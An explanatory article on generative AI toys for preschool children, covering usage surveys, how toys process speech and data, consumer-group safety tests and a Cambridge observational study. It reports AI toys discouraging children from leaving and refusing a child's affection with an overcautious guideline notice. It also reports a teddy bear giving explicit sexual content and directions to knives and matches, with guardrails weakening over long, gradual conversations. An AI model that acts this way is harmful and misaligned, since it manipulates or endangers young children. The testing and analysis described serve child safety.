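# Generative AI and preschool children: safety, design, parental oversight and data protection

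## Very young children and the AI systems they meet

Generative AI is software that composes new text, speech or images in reply to a request. Older talking toys played lines from a stored set, but a generative system produces a new answer each time, so nobody, not even its maker, has read the answer before a child hears it. Systems that answer in words run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Preschool children, those under about six who have not started formal schooling, now talk to such systems at home, usually before they can read or type.

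### How a preschool child comes to use generative AI

Very young children meet generative AI most visibly through AI toys, which hold open-ended conversations by sending a child's speech to a language model. Curio, a Silicon Valley company, sells eight plush characters, each containing a box with a microphone and a speaker. Toy makers typically pay a provider such as OpenAI or Google to use its model. Raicu's *Bunnies That Switch Voices, Sunflowers That Claim to Be Cacti* quotes the US consumer group PIRG, which observed that companies market these toys for ages 3 to 12 but build them largely on the technology behind adult chatbots.

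A young child can use a chatbot on a parent's phone without the family buying anything. The parent opens the chatbot in voice mode and hands over the phone, and the child asks about dinosaurs, using an adult's account with an adult's settings. Google (2026) says it collects transcripts and recordings of sessions with Gemini Live, its spoken chatbot, along with any video or screens the user shares. Accounts for children are newer. In March 2025, Axios' *Study zeroes in on AI's youngest users* (2025) gave the minimum age as 13 for ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, and 18 for Anthropic's Claude. Google has since opened Gemini to younger children whose parents manage the account.

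Many homes had smart speakers before generative AI became widely available. A speaker's assistant counts as generative only when it composes its replies, and parents may not know whether theirs does. Amazon keeps recordings from its children's version of Alexa so that parents can review them and the company can improve the service.

The last way young children meet AI is through image and story generators, which an adult may operate for them by uploading a photograph or typing the request. Some researchers have built story systems for adults and children to use together. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes StoryBuddy, which parents use to prepare an interactive story that they can read with their child or that the child can use alone.

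### How many young children use it

The firmest numbers come from the United States. Pew Research Center surveyed parents there in May 2025 and published the results that October in *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*. Among parents of a child aged 5 to 12, 8% said the child uses AI chatbots, and the share rises steeply with the child's age.

| Child's age | Uses a voice assistant | Uses an AI chatbot |
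|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 12% | no figure |
| 2 to 4 | 27% | no figure |
| 5 to 7 | 36% | 3% |
| 8 to 10 | 46% | 7% |
| 11 to 12 | 53% | 15% |

Pew's 3% figure is for the age band closest to preschool, and most children in that band are at school. The voice assistant column includes babies, but it covers assistants of every kind, even those that only set timers and play songs.

Other surveys give much higher figures, mostly because they asked a different question. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, polled 1,578 parents of children aged 8 or younger for a report released in February 2025. THE Journal's *Research* (2025) reported that 29% said their child had used AI for school-related learning. That wording covers far more than chatbots. The organisation's research director, Supreet Mann, also told Axios that the notable findings concerned children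 aged 5 to 8. She said use among under-fives was "a pretty small percentage of the overall population".

Morning Consult's *Gen Alpha 2026 Media and Entertainment Trends* (2026) reports a more recent poll of 1,018 US parents, conducted in May 2026. In it, 31% said their child, aged anywhere from 0 to 12, had used a chatbot for homework or learning in the past three months. Another 14% reported use of an image or video generator, and 12% an AI companion or social app. The polling company did not split these answers by age, but more than half the children in the sample were under seven. If none of those younger children had used a chatbot, the rate among the 7- to 12-year-olds would be near 70% on the raw counts. Either many very young children use chatbots or parents overstated their children's use. Overstatement is at least possible, because only 27% of parents of children aged 0 to 3 in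 the same poll said their child spends no time on social media.

Sales estimates and purchase surveys exist for AI toys, but there is little data on how children actually play with them. Spichak's *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (2026) gives an estimate of 22 million AI toys sold worldwide in 2025. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,004 US parents of children up to 8 in December 2025, and a combined 49% had bought such a toy or were considering one, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). In Britain, *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026), from the national standards body BSI, reports that 50% of children have an AI toy or learning device, but that figure includes tablets and covers children up to 16.

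None of these surveys gives the share of under-fives who use generative AI. In *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), the British communications regulator Ofcom reports that 65% of parents of children aged 6 months to 2 years say their child goes online, but it gives figures on AI use only for ages 8 to 17. The US census of children's AI use that Common Sense Media (2026) released in June starts at age 9. Mann's remark, now 21 months old, is still the closest thing to an estimate.

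### What sets this age apart

Preschool children cannot read a privacy notice, an age warning or a label that says "AI". *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) notes that EU data protection law recognises children's limited ability to understand the risks of data processing and relies on parental consent instead. It adds that parents often lack the information to judge for themselves. Oh and colleagues, citing earlier research on connected toys, note that small children may also not understand that other people could access what they tell a toy.

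Young children also readily attribute feelings to objects. This is ordinary with a stuffed rabbit, which does nothing to confirm the belief, but an AI toy can use the child's name, recall yesterday's conversation and say that it missed them. In one study that Oh and colleagues summarise, researchers gave children toys that simulated emotions and remembered things, and the children saw them as social beings even when the toys did not respond as expected. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) states that children of 5 and under cannot reliably tell AI from real people, but the evidence is less settled. Research on primary-school children suggests that they do not fully equate the two, and it is not known how far this holds at three or four.

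Children of this age are still learning how friendship works. In *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, a review concerned with birth to age 5, the paediatric specialists Çeri and Yılmaz (2026) argue that talking to AI lacks reciprocity. When two people talk, each one's feelings change in response to the other. A language model can produce a fitting reply without having feelings, so the exchange only looks reciprocal. They argue that if such talk crowds out time with people, the child gets less practice at reading faces, negotiating and coping when a playmate wants something else. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the studies they cite for it involved preteens at an outdoor camp, primary-school pupils and a mixed-age group in autism programmes, and that the mechanisms may work differently in under-fives.

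Preschool children do much of their learning by pretending. According to Oh and colleagues, simple symbolic play, such as using a block as a telephone, appears at around 18 months. Make-believe becomes more frequent between ages two and three, and children take on roles during the preschool years. A meta-analysis of 34 studies found that pretend play is correlated with social competence, and in one controlled trial dramatic pretend games improved four-year-olds' emotional self-control. Researchers disagree about whether pretending in general causes better development. With an AI toy, it matters most who directs the game. A cardboard box leaves every decision to the child, but an AI toy that can endlessly generate plot and characters may take over the story.

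Young children also learn from adults' replies. Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago who fits young children with cochlear implants, told Spichak that nurturing talk from a caregiver feeds the brain the way milk feeds the body. The usual worry about screens is that they displace this talk. Çeri and Yılmaz cite a meta-analysis of 38 studies in which more screen use was associated with lower language scores, with a correlation of −0.14. That link is weak, accounting for about 2% of the variation between children, and it concerns screens in general, whereas an AI toy answers the child. Screen time, the standard measure, doesn't distinguish between watching a fixed video and talking with a chatbot. It is an open question whether a machine's answers give children any of the benefit of a parent's.

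### One sentence through an AI toy

Suppose a four-year-old holds a stuffed rabbit up to a talking bear and says, "Wabbit is sad 'cause Daddy's in hospital." The details of what happens next vary by maker, but two companies have published their own accounts, which are complete enough to trace the process. FoloToy, which makes the Kumma teddy bear that failed safety tests in 2025, publishes instructions for people who want to run its toys from their own server. Curio has written descriptions for parents.

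A Curio toy enters listening mode when someone shakes it or presses the power button, and stays in that mode until someone says "shut off", holds the button down or leaves the toy inactive for ten minutes. Four-year-olds shake toys, so a child may turn on listening mode by accident. The toy sends what its microphone picks up to the maker over the family's wifi, including the voices of anyone else talking in the room. Curio warns parents that a toy may pick up conversations they did not want it to.

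Next, software turns the sound into text. FoloToy's *Using Your Own API* describes a system in which the toy streams audio to a server, which then calls a speech-to-text service from a company such as OpenAI, Microsoft (Azure) or Alibaba. The company that runs the server and the speech company may therefore both have audio of the child's voice. A small child's pronunciation can also cause errors at this stage. If the software transcribes "Wabbit" as "Robert", the toy will respond as if the child were talking about someone called Robert. Common Sense Media found significant problems with voice recognition when it tested three toys, but it used accounts set to ages 6 to 13, so the result doesn't show how often such toys misunderstand four-year-olds.

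Before sending the transcript to the model, the server puts the maker's instructions, called the system prompt, in front of it. The default in FoloToy's *Change System Prompt* tells the model that the user is speaking over a phone, that replies should be a sentence or two, and that if something makes no sense, the model has probably misheard. That last instruction doesn't help with Robert, because a sad boy whose father is in hospital makes sense. The prompt also tells the model not to try to end chats, which seems to have been written for adults and is an odd rule for a child's toy. A second text describes the character, in the sample case a kind and lively companion who praises children and speaks so that 5-year-olds can follow. FoloToy may well use other wording in the toys it runs itself. Parents can sometimes add their own instructions. Curio's app, for example, lets them ask for more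 talk about dinosaurs. This does not always work. *AI Teddy Bears*, a buyer's account, reports that a bear called Witpaw ignored the instructions he gave it.

The toy may also send earlier conversation to the model. The default in FoloToy's *Role Configuration* is to send none, so the model would not receive what the child said about the hospital a minute ago, but whoever runs the server can change the setting to include more. ToyTalk, the system behind *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), a study in which young children designed toy characters, sends the 12 most recent messages plus a running summary of earlier ones. More history helps the toy follow the conversation, but it also gives whoever runs the model more information about the family each time the child speaks.

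The model provider now receives the words, and its model composes a reply. It is hard for a parent to find out which provider a toy uses. FoloToy's configuration page lists 18 services that can supply the model, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Google says developers may not use its AI in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys online whose sellers claim to use Gemini, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. Curio describes its model as built specifically for its toys, but its *Is My Child's AI Toy Safe From Hackers?* also refers to a third-party AI service, which Curio says keeps data only for the length of a single conversation. The obvious failure at this step is a reply that is false, frightening or unfit for a child.

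Filters are supposed to catch unsuitable replies. They are one kind of guardrail, a term for any instruction, filter or training that keeps answers within set limits. A filter can check the child's words before they reach the model or the model's reply before it reaches the child, and the company that runs the filter sees the text. FoloToy lists three main server components, for speech recognition, reply generation and speech output. It doesn't list a separate filter, so the protection may be in the model or its instructions. Streaming makes filtering harder. FoloToy's toys accept only replies that arrive in pieces, so checking a complete answer would mean holding back the first words until the last had arrived. Filters also block harmless remarks, so a child who mentions hospitals might get a stiff refusal.

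The approved text then goes to a speech service, perhaps run by another company such as ElevenLabs, which returns an audio file for the toy to play. This company receives the reply and not the child's own sentence, but a reply such as "I'm sorry your daddy is in hospital" reveals most of what the child said. The voice is fluent and warm whether or not the words are right. Witpaw's app offers to clone the parent's voice, so the bear could say something wrong to a child in their mother's voice.

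AI toys can keep records of a child's conversations after they end. Curio says it deletes recordings once it has transcribed them and transcripts after 90 days, and parents can read or delete them sooner in the app. Witpaw's app shows the chat history separately from stored memories and summaries, so a parent who clears the history would need to check whether the others were deleted too. The National (2025) reported that the robot maker Miko warns it may share some data with outside game developers and advertising partners. Copies can be stored in the toy, the app and the servers, and an intruder who breaks into the least secure of these could learn, for example, that a named child's father is ill.

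AI toys do not strictly require extensive data collection. Common Sense Media's conclusion that they cannot function without it describes the products it tested. *The Easy Way to Build Interactive AI Toys for Your Kids* presents Open Toys, a kit whose language model runs on a computer in the family's home. The parent chooses the model, and it does not change without the parent's knowledge. The model could still say something unsuitable, and setting up the kit requires an Apple computer and some patient work with circuit boards.

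## The Kumma teddy bear and the tests of what AI toys say

The consumer group PIRG publishes a report on dangerous toys every year before Christmas, usually covering choking hazards, lead and magnets. For the 40th edition, in November 2025, PIRG's researchers also bought four AI toys and talked to them.

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the toys as sold for ages 3 to 12, but that range is Curio's, for a stuffed rocket named Grok. Miko 3, a small robot with a screen for a face, is for ages 5 to 10. FoloToy gave no age for Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside. The fourth toy, Robot MINI, could not stay connected to the internet long enough to test, so the findings come from the other three.

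The researchers set the user's age to 5 on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no such setting. They asked the toys about household dangers, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. Because the toys' answers varied, PIRG presents the replies as a sample.

| | Kumma | Grok | Miko 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told testers where to find | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Plastic bags | Matches, plastic bags |
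| Adult topics, short talks | Gave some information, then changed the subject | Usually changed the subject | Usually suggested asking a grown-up |
| Adult topics, long talks | Discussed sex explicitly | Kept to its limits | Rarely held a long conversation |
| When a tester wanted to leave | Accepted it | Sometimes objected | Sometimes objected |

Kumma's worst replies came in the long conversations, when it was running its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a tester raised one sexual topic, the bear went into detail, introduced new sexual themes and asked which sounded most fun. One of these conversations had started with Peppa Pig. FoloToy also let owners switch to other companies' models. With one from the French company Mistral, the bear explained step by step how to light a match, while warning that matches are for grown-ups. A parent who switches models may change how safe the toy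 is without realising it.

### The suspension and the bear's return

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after the report came out, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and carried out an internal safety audit. The National reported that the company then made changes to the bear. By mid-December Kumma was on sale again. At the CES electronics show in January, other toy makers insisted that they were taking precautions to keep their toys suitable for children, according to the Daily Tribune's *AI-powered toys raise safety, privacy concerns* (2026).

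It is not clear which model the bear used after its return. In March 2026 FoloToy claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore suggests in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. OpenAI would not clarify. FoloToy advertises another toy, a panda called Momo, as "Powered By GPT", which gives parents very little information.

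### Why guardrails weaken in long conversations

PIRG's researchers talked to the toys for up to an hour because they knew that chatbots' guardrails often fail in long conversations, especially when the user approaches a topic gradually. That August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows.

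Part of the reason is that the maker's instructions are nearly all of the text the model receives at the start, but their share shrinks as the conversation grows. If the instructions are 300 words long and the child and the toy together speak 100 words a minute, the instructions make up less than 5% of the text after an hour, assuming the server sends the whole conversation.

Models also tend to match the earlier parts of a conversation, so a reply that goes slightly too far makes the next one more likely to do the same. A filter that checks one message at a time can miss this gradual change, because no single message goes much beyond the one before. Training may also fail to prevent it if it consists mostly of short exchanges. PIRG tested Kumma from the outside, so it could not tell which of these weaknesses mattered most.

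Miko 3 avoided the problem because it quickly forgot what it was told. When a tester told the robot his favourite colour and immediately asked what it was, the robot did not know, although in a separate chat mode it could remember such things for a few turns. Forgetting so quickly makes a toy dull to talk to, but it gives a conversation little chance to drift. Grok did better on this point and kept to its limits in longer conversations as well, so decline is not inevitable. Makers still have to weigh a toy's memory against its safety. They could have a toy start afresh every ten minutes, for example, but a child in the middle of a story would notice that the toy had lost the thread.

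### Why an adult's filter does not fit a three-year-old

Filters for general chatbots mainly screen for material that could harm or offend anyone, such as explicit sex, graphic violence or encouragement of self-harm. Information about where people keep knives doesn't fall into these categories. It is right to give it to an adult, who is probably cooking in someone else's kitchen, but a three-year-old can ask the same question. To protect that child, the system has to consider the speaker's age and treat ordinary facts about the home as hazards.

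Kumma often advised asking an adult for help but gave the location in the same reply. That might be adequate for a ten-year-old, but a three-year-old may remember only where to look. An age setting doesn't necessarily solve this, since Miko 3 told testers where to find matches even when the user's age was set to 5.

The toys' wide age ranges make filtering harder. A filter strict enough for a three-year-old would frustrate a twelve-year-old with a school project about fire. Some answers would pass a filter and still bother parents. All three toys answered questions about religion, and Miko 3 described the Bible as a mix of history and imagination. PIRG argued that many parents would want to have that conversation themselves.

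### Common Sense Media's assessment

In January 2026 Common Sense Media published its own tests of Miko 3, Bondu and another Curio toy, Grem. Its researchers asked the toys set questions and played with them freely. They also read the privacy policies, tried the parental controls and judged the replies against the organisation's own rubric. They rated 27% of the outputs unsuitable for children, for problems including self-harm, drugs, risky advice and unsafe role play. Replies were also often too complex for young children. When the voice recognition worked, the toys could handle simple requests, such as for a joke or an animal noise. They also often corrected obvious stereotypes.

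The assessment compares its 27% with a poll in which only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the actual rate is much higher. But the 27% is a share of replies, while the 4% is a share of families. If 27% of replies in everyday play were unsuitable, and each reply were independent of the others, a child would have about a 96% chance of hearing at least one unsuitable reply in the first ten. Parents miss a good deal, and 33% of them were unsure whether the toy had ever said anything inappropriate, but it is still hard to believe that so many families would have noticed nothing. The 27% is better read as a failure rate under questioning that included difficult topics.

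Common Sense Media (2026) advises against giving AI toys to any child of 5 or under, and recommends extreme caution for ages 6 to 12. None of its test accounts was set to an age below 6, so its strictest advice is for the age group it tested least. It objects to the toys for under-fives mainly on developmental grounds, arguing that they encourage attachment, confuse children about relationships and take time from play with people. These worries are reasonable, but counting bad replies cannot confirm them. Bondu and Miko did not respond to Education Week when it reported on the assessment.

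### What adult testers can and cannot show

Both groups of testers were adults looking for faults, which is a good way to find out what a toy can say. A single explicit reply proves that a guardrail can fail, but it doesn't show how often a child would hear one. Murray and colleagues note that a child would be unlikely to use the sexual term that triggered Kumma's explicit replies, or to ask the later questions in the same way. They also cite a newspaper report in which someone got another Curio toy to say where to find several dangerous items, but only by pressing it harder than a young child might.

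On the other hand, testing with adults gives a toy fewer chances to mishear. Miko 3 still sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a shooting game meant for players aged 17 and over, and began talking about the game. This happened to several researchers, including when the age was set to 5, and to one even after he had trained the robot to recognise his voice. The robot never described the game's violence, but it brought up the game without being asked a leading question, and such mistakes could well be more common with a three-year-old. Tests with adults may therefore understate the risk from accidents while exaggerating the risk from deliberate questions.

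No child took part in these tests, so they cannot show whether a bad reply would frighten a four-year-old, lead the child to search the kitchen for something dangerous, or pass unnoticed. Better evidence would come from watching children play with AI toys, as researchers in Cambridge have done, or from transcripts of real conversations like those exposed at Bondu.

### Toys that discourage a child from leaving

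PIRG's researchers also told each toy that they wanted to stop. Grok sometimes said a cheerful goodbye and sometimes expressed disappointment and proposed another activity. Miko 3 once showed a scared face and shook its body as if saying no. When asked how it would feel if the tester left, it said it would be very sad. When a researcher said he wanted to play with his friends, the robot started a nursery-rhyme video. PIRG could not tell whether the company, Miko, had designed the robot to do that, and the response may have been a misunderstanding.

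A four-year-old who believes that the robot will be sad has a reason to keep playing, but neither set of tests measured whether children play for longer as a result. Miko 3 also had more familiar ways of bringing children back, including a daily bonus of virtual gems and on-screen suggestions that sometimes led to content behind a subscription. Its packaging addressed the child as "best buddy". In Common Sense Media's poll, 22% of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion, and 56% specifically did not.

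Parents had few ways to step in. Miko's paid subscription offered a daily time limit, but when PIRG set it to 30 minutes, the robot kept working after 30 minutes because the limit covered only the children's area of the phone app. The app also reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour. Curio did better, showing full transcripts in the parent's app during the conversation. None of the three toys could alert a parent when a sensitive subject came up.

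This behaviour can be fixed. In 2026, PIRG found that Miko 3 was less likely to protest at the end of a conversation and that its chatbot could be turned off altogether (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*).

### Models for adults in toys for children

In March 2026 PIRG described a gap in the age limits set by the companies that supply the models. The limits, usually 13 or 18, cover only people who use the provider's own chatbot. With a toy, the provider's customer is the toy company, which has agreed to separate rules for developers. The child never opens an account, so the age limit doesn't apply.

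More than two dozen toys were advertised online as running on leading models, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. To see how hard it would be to make another, PIRG applied for developer access. Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated a talking teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

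Google's rules for developers prohibited products for minors, whereas OpenAI allowed toy makers to use its models but made them responsible for protecting children. Under OpenAI's usage policies, developers had to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to sexual or violent content.

OpenAI has defended this arrangement twice. In 2025 it told PIRG that it gives developers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. It also said that no one under 13 may use any of its models, which is hard to reconcile with supplying them to toy makers. In March 2026 it said that its rules apply to every developer, that it acts against those who break them, and that it uses classifiers (programs that sort text automatically) to help prevent harm to minors.

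Making the toy company responsible makes some sense, because it knows how old its customers are and writes the toy's instructions, whereas the provider sees only text arriving from an account. But a provider that doesn't ask what an account is for cannot know which accounts need closer attention. R.J. Cross, a co-author of PIRG's reports, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who says they are making a product for children. Asking at sign-up would be easy, but it would not stop a developer who lies, so the finished toys would need to be checked as well.

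Parents can't easily make up for this. According to Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* (2026), more than 100 organisations, experts and family members signed a letter in January 2026 asking toy makers to publish their answers to a Senate inquiry and complaining that companies are not open enough about which models they use. When PIRG looked in 2025, Curio's privacy policy listed OpenAI and Perplexity AI among the companies that might receive a child's information, but didn't specify which model answered the child.

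In 2025, OpenAI announced a partnership with Mattel, one of the largest toy makers, which makes Barbie and Fisher-Price toys. In a statement published by Senator Gillibrand's office, US senators questioned why OpenAI would agree to this while advising that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. Mattel's first products from the partnership are not aimed at under-13s, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

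### The 2026 tests

PIRG tested seven AI toys for its November 2026 report, and two failed in much the way Kumma had. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) identifies them as the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which is marketed for children as young as 3. Both gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous things in the home, and the panda also explained how to light a match. Their filters became less reliable as the conversations went on, the same weakness that tests of Kumma had made public a year earlier.

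PIRG had already got explicit replies from Alilo's bunny in 2025, and the company said that December that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed" review. In 2026, PIRG concluded that any fixes Alilo had made were not enough. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys PIRG had flagged.

Kumma, by contrast, now cut off inappropriate conversations, including long ones. This is good evidence that a maker can fix such a toy, but it does not show which change worked, and a later change of model could undo the fix. Miko told Giella that PIRG had identified its platform as having the most consistent guardrails, and that Miko's own benchmarks placed it ahead of leading general-purpose models on child safety. The first claim is more credible because PIRG has no stake in selling the robot.

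Two toys also raised privacy concerns. Curio's Grok and the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on. Grok had done the same in 2025, when it surprised the researchers by joining in. The Ropet also photographed a researcher unexpectedly, even in "Minor Mode", which its maker says prevents the toy from taking new photos.

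## The Cambridge observations of young children with an AI toy

In the spring of 2025, two researchers from Cambridge gave 14 children aged 3 to 5 an AI toy and filmed them playing with it. Emily Goodacre is a developmental psychologist, and Jenny Gibson is a professor of neurodiversity and developmental psychology. In March 2026 they published the first report of their year-long project, AI in the Early Years. According to WIRED's *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys* (2026), this was the first study of a group of children and their parents playing with an AI toy that was already on sale.

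The Cambridge team had little earlier research to build on. They searched four databases for *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* and got 346 results, but only seven were studies of generative AI toys for children aged five and under. These seven dealt with teaching children about AI, toy design and users' experience, and contained almost no evidence on children's development, mental health or privacy. Spichak reports that all seven came out between 2019 and 2022, before large language models were in wide use.

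The toy in the Cambridge study was Gabbo, a plush robot made by Curio. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how the researchers worked with Babyzone, an early-years charity, to film the play sessions at London children's centres. Afterwards they interviewed each child and a parent, using drawing to help the children talk. They also surveyed early-years educators, and held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. A child-poverty charity commissioned the project, which focused on areas of high disadvantage.

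The researchers kept the study small so that they could look closely at each child's play. Sessions lasted 6 to 15 minutes, according to the careers site AcademicJobs, so the total would be at most three and a half hours of play. That is enough to see how a conversation goes wrong, but not to estimate how often this happens in children's homes. No comparison group played with an ordinary soft toy, and the researchers did not measure the children's later development. They tested only one toy, in the version on sale in early 2025.

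### "I'm sad"

One three-year-old told Gabbo, "I'm sad." The toy replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot," and asked what they should talk about next.

Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* reports that the toy misheard the sentence as "you're sad". WIRED describes a similar moment, possibly the same one, in which a parent said "You're sad" to the child and the toy responded as if the parent were talking to it. In both accounts, the language model received words that seemed to be about the toy, and its reply made sense as an answer to them. A filter for harmful content would have had nothing to block.

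The two causes need different fixes. If Gabbo misheard the child, Curio needs speech recognition that works better on three-year-olds' voices. If Gabbo confused the speakers, it needs to identify who is talking and to whom, which is harder in a room with several people. Curio could also reduce the damage by instructing the model to check whether the child is all right whenever it receives a remark about sadness.

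The researchers worry that the reply may have signalled to the child that his sadness was unimportant. Goodacre also worries that children will take their feelings to a toy instead of an adult, and get comfort from neither. The sessions could not test this because adults were present throughout. A cheerful reply matters much less when a parent is beside the child than when the child is alone.

### Taking turns and playing together

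Gabbo's turn-taking caused some of the trouble. Its microphone did not pick up speech while the toy was talking, so children could not interrupt it and anything they said was lost. In a counting game, for instance, the child and the toy could easily lose their place.

The toy also cut children off when they paused mid-sentence, as Restin (2026) reports in *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*. Voice systems commonly treat a short silence as the end of a turn, but a three-year-old may still be thinking of the next word. It would help if the toy waited longer, but this would slow every reply.

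Goodacre told WIRED that these problems sometimes stopped children from progressing in their game. Some carried on regardless, but several became visibly frustrated. She is concerned because children up to the age of 5 are still learning to speak and form relationships, and both involve taking turns, which even babies do. One parent feared that using such a toy for a long time would change how their child spoke, but the 15-minute sessions with Gabbo were too short to show whether it would.

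Including a third person in play was even harder. *A super-duper awesome pet*, the project's paper on the play sessions, reports that children wanted to include other people in their games. Gabbo sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, and Goodacre said it was virtually impossible for a child to bring a parent into the conversation effectively. Chatbots generally converse with one user at a time, but a child at play may be talking to a toy, a father and a brother at once.

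### The imaginary present

Another three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present. "I can't open the present," it replied, and changed the subject.

This time the toy seems to have heard the child correctly. Its answer was true but no use in a game. With an ordinary teddy bear, the child can open the present for it without being told that the bear can't. Gabbo also told children that it could not pretend to be asleep or hold a cushion. When a girl tried to put it to bed, it said that it never got tired and was always ready for more fun.

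One pretend game did work, a countdown to a rocket launch that Gabbo suggested. The toy began with "Three", the child said "Two, one", and the toy finished with "Blast off!" Goodacre suspects that it succeeded because the toy had started it. Children playing together negotiate and sometimes argue about what happens next. She asked whether a game with Gabbo succeeds only when the toy determines what happens.

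The countdown may instead have succeeded because it consists entirely of words, whereas opening a present, holding a cushion and going to sleep all require a body. One success isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but researchers could test this by having children propose countdowns and the toy propose bedtime, then seeing which games last.

The toy's literal answers probably come from its instructions or its model's training, since language models can generally play a part when asked. Makers have a good reason to ensure that a toy doesn't mislead children about what it is. Goodacre herself wants toys to convey that they are computers, without life or feelings, a duty she calls "relational integrity". But a toy that applies this rule in the middle of a game will spoil the game. Adults often pretend with children without deceiving them, as when a father drinks imaginary tea from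 an empty cup.

A toy that joined in with everything would also be dangerous. Kitty Hamilton, co-founder of the British campaign group Set@16, told WIRED that she dreads a toy suggesting that a child fly out of the window.

The developmental concern is whether the child or the toy makes up the game. Oh and colleagues report that children's social competence is more closely related to the quality and complexity of their pretend play than to how much they pretend, so a toy that keeps a child pretending for longer may not help much. In one study they describe, of 32 children aged three to seven, electronic sounds and visual effects helped the children give objects new meanings and agree on a shared pretend scene, though they sometimes made conflicts worse. Gabbo's answers, however, clearly interrupted play. It is unknown whether such interruptions affect a child's imagination, and if the toy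 doesn't accept a present, the child can still give it to someone else.

### "I love you"

A five-year-old told Gabbo that she loved it. "As a friendly reminder," it replied, "please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided."

Restin attributes this to a child-safety filter on the OpenAI model behind the toy. That is plausible because the sentence sounds like a notice to an adult customer. The software may have treated a small child's affection as the start of the romantic or sexual talk it was supposed to prevent. Gibson told Dezeen that guardrails are important but this was perhaps "an instance of overcompensation".

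The guardrail stopped Gabbo from telling the child that it loved her back, which Gibson would not want a toy to do either. But the researchers objected that a five-year-old could not understand the reply, and that it did not explain why the subject was off limits. Gibson suggests the toy instead say that this is sweet, explain that it is a toy without feelings like the child's, and offer a hug. She added that makers would need to test even this with families first.

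A scripted answer of this kind is easy to write. Recognising when to use it is harder, because children express affection in many ways and some sexual language also contains the word "love". A maker that loosens the filter to allow a four-year-old's "I love you" has to make sure the filter still blocks conversations like those PIRG had with Kumma.

### What parents and educators hoped for

Most parents and educators in the study felt that AI toys could help children develop communication skills. Some parents who had just watched their own children with Gabbo were enthusiastic, and one told the researchers, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." But the study did not measure whether the children's language improved. The reading experiments with talking programs are a better test of this.

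*Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, the project's paper on the survey, focus groups and workshop, reports that the educators could see a role for AI toys in language and communication but thought social roles such as friend were inappropriate. They also feared unknown effects, especially on privacy and safeguarding, the British term for protecting children from abuse and neglect. Another worry was that, if the toys do help, the benefits may reach only the families who can afford them.

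In the survey, 69% of respondents said the early-years sector needed more guidance, and nearly 50% did not know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children. According to AcademicJobs, there were 39 respondents, so the 69% would be 27 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The researchers also issued an open invitation to people who work or volunteer with young children, so those already worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey shows that some practitioners want help, but it cannot reliably be used to estimate how many do across Britain.

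Oh and colleagues interviewed ten American parents of children aged 4 to 15, who expressed a similar mixture of hope and fear about AI's ability to take on a character in pretend play. They thought it could help parents join in family games and make role play accessible to more children, but feared that children would lose their own imagination, become attached to the AI and spend less time with people. These parents were responding to a description and two storyboards, so their answers show what parents expect, whereas the London interviews followed a play session.

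### How older children test AI toys

Two other studies from 2026 looked at how school-age children make sense of AI toys. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues watched eight children play with Gabbo and two other Curio toys. *If My Toy Could Talk* followed 76 children who used ToyTalk to design AI versions of toys they already had.

| | Cambridge | Dangol and colleagues | *If My Toy Could Talk* |
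|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 14, aged 3 to 5 | 8, aged 6 to 11 | 76, aged 7 to 9 |
| What they used | Gabbo | Gabbo, Grem and Grok | Talking versions of their own toys, on a screen |
| Setting | London children's centres | A university design group | Five elementary schools |
| Time | 6 to 15 minutes each | Two sessions | Two weeks |

The children in the design group began by asking the toys for their names, birthdays and favourite numbers, as they might ask a new classmate. One girl was disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time.

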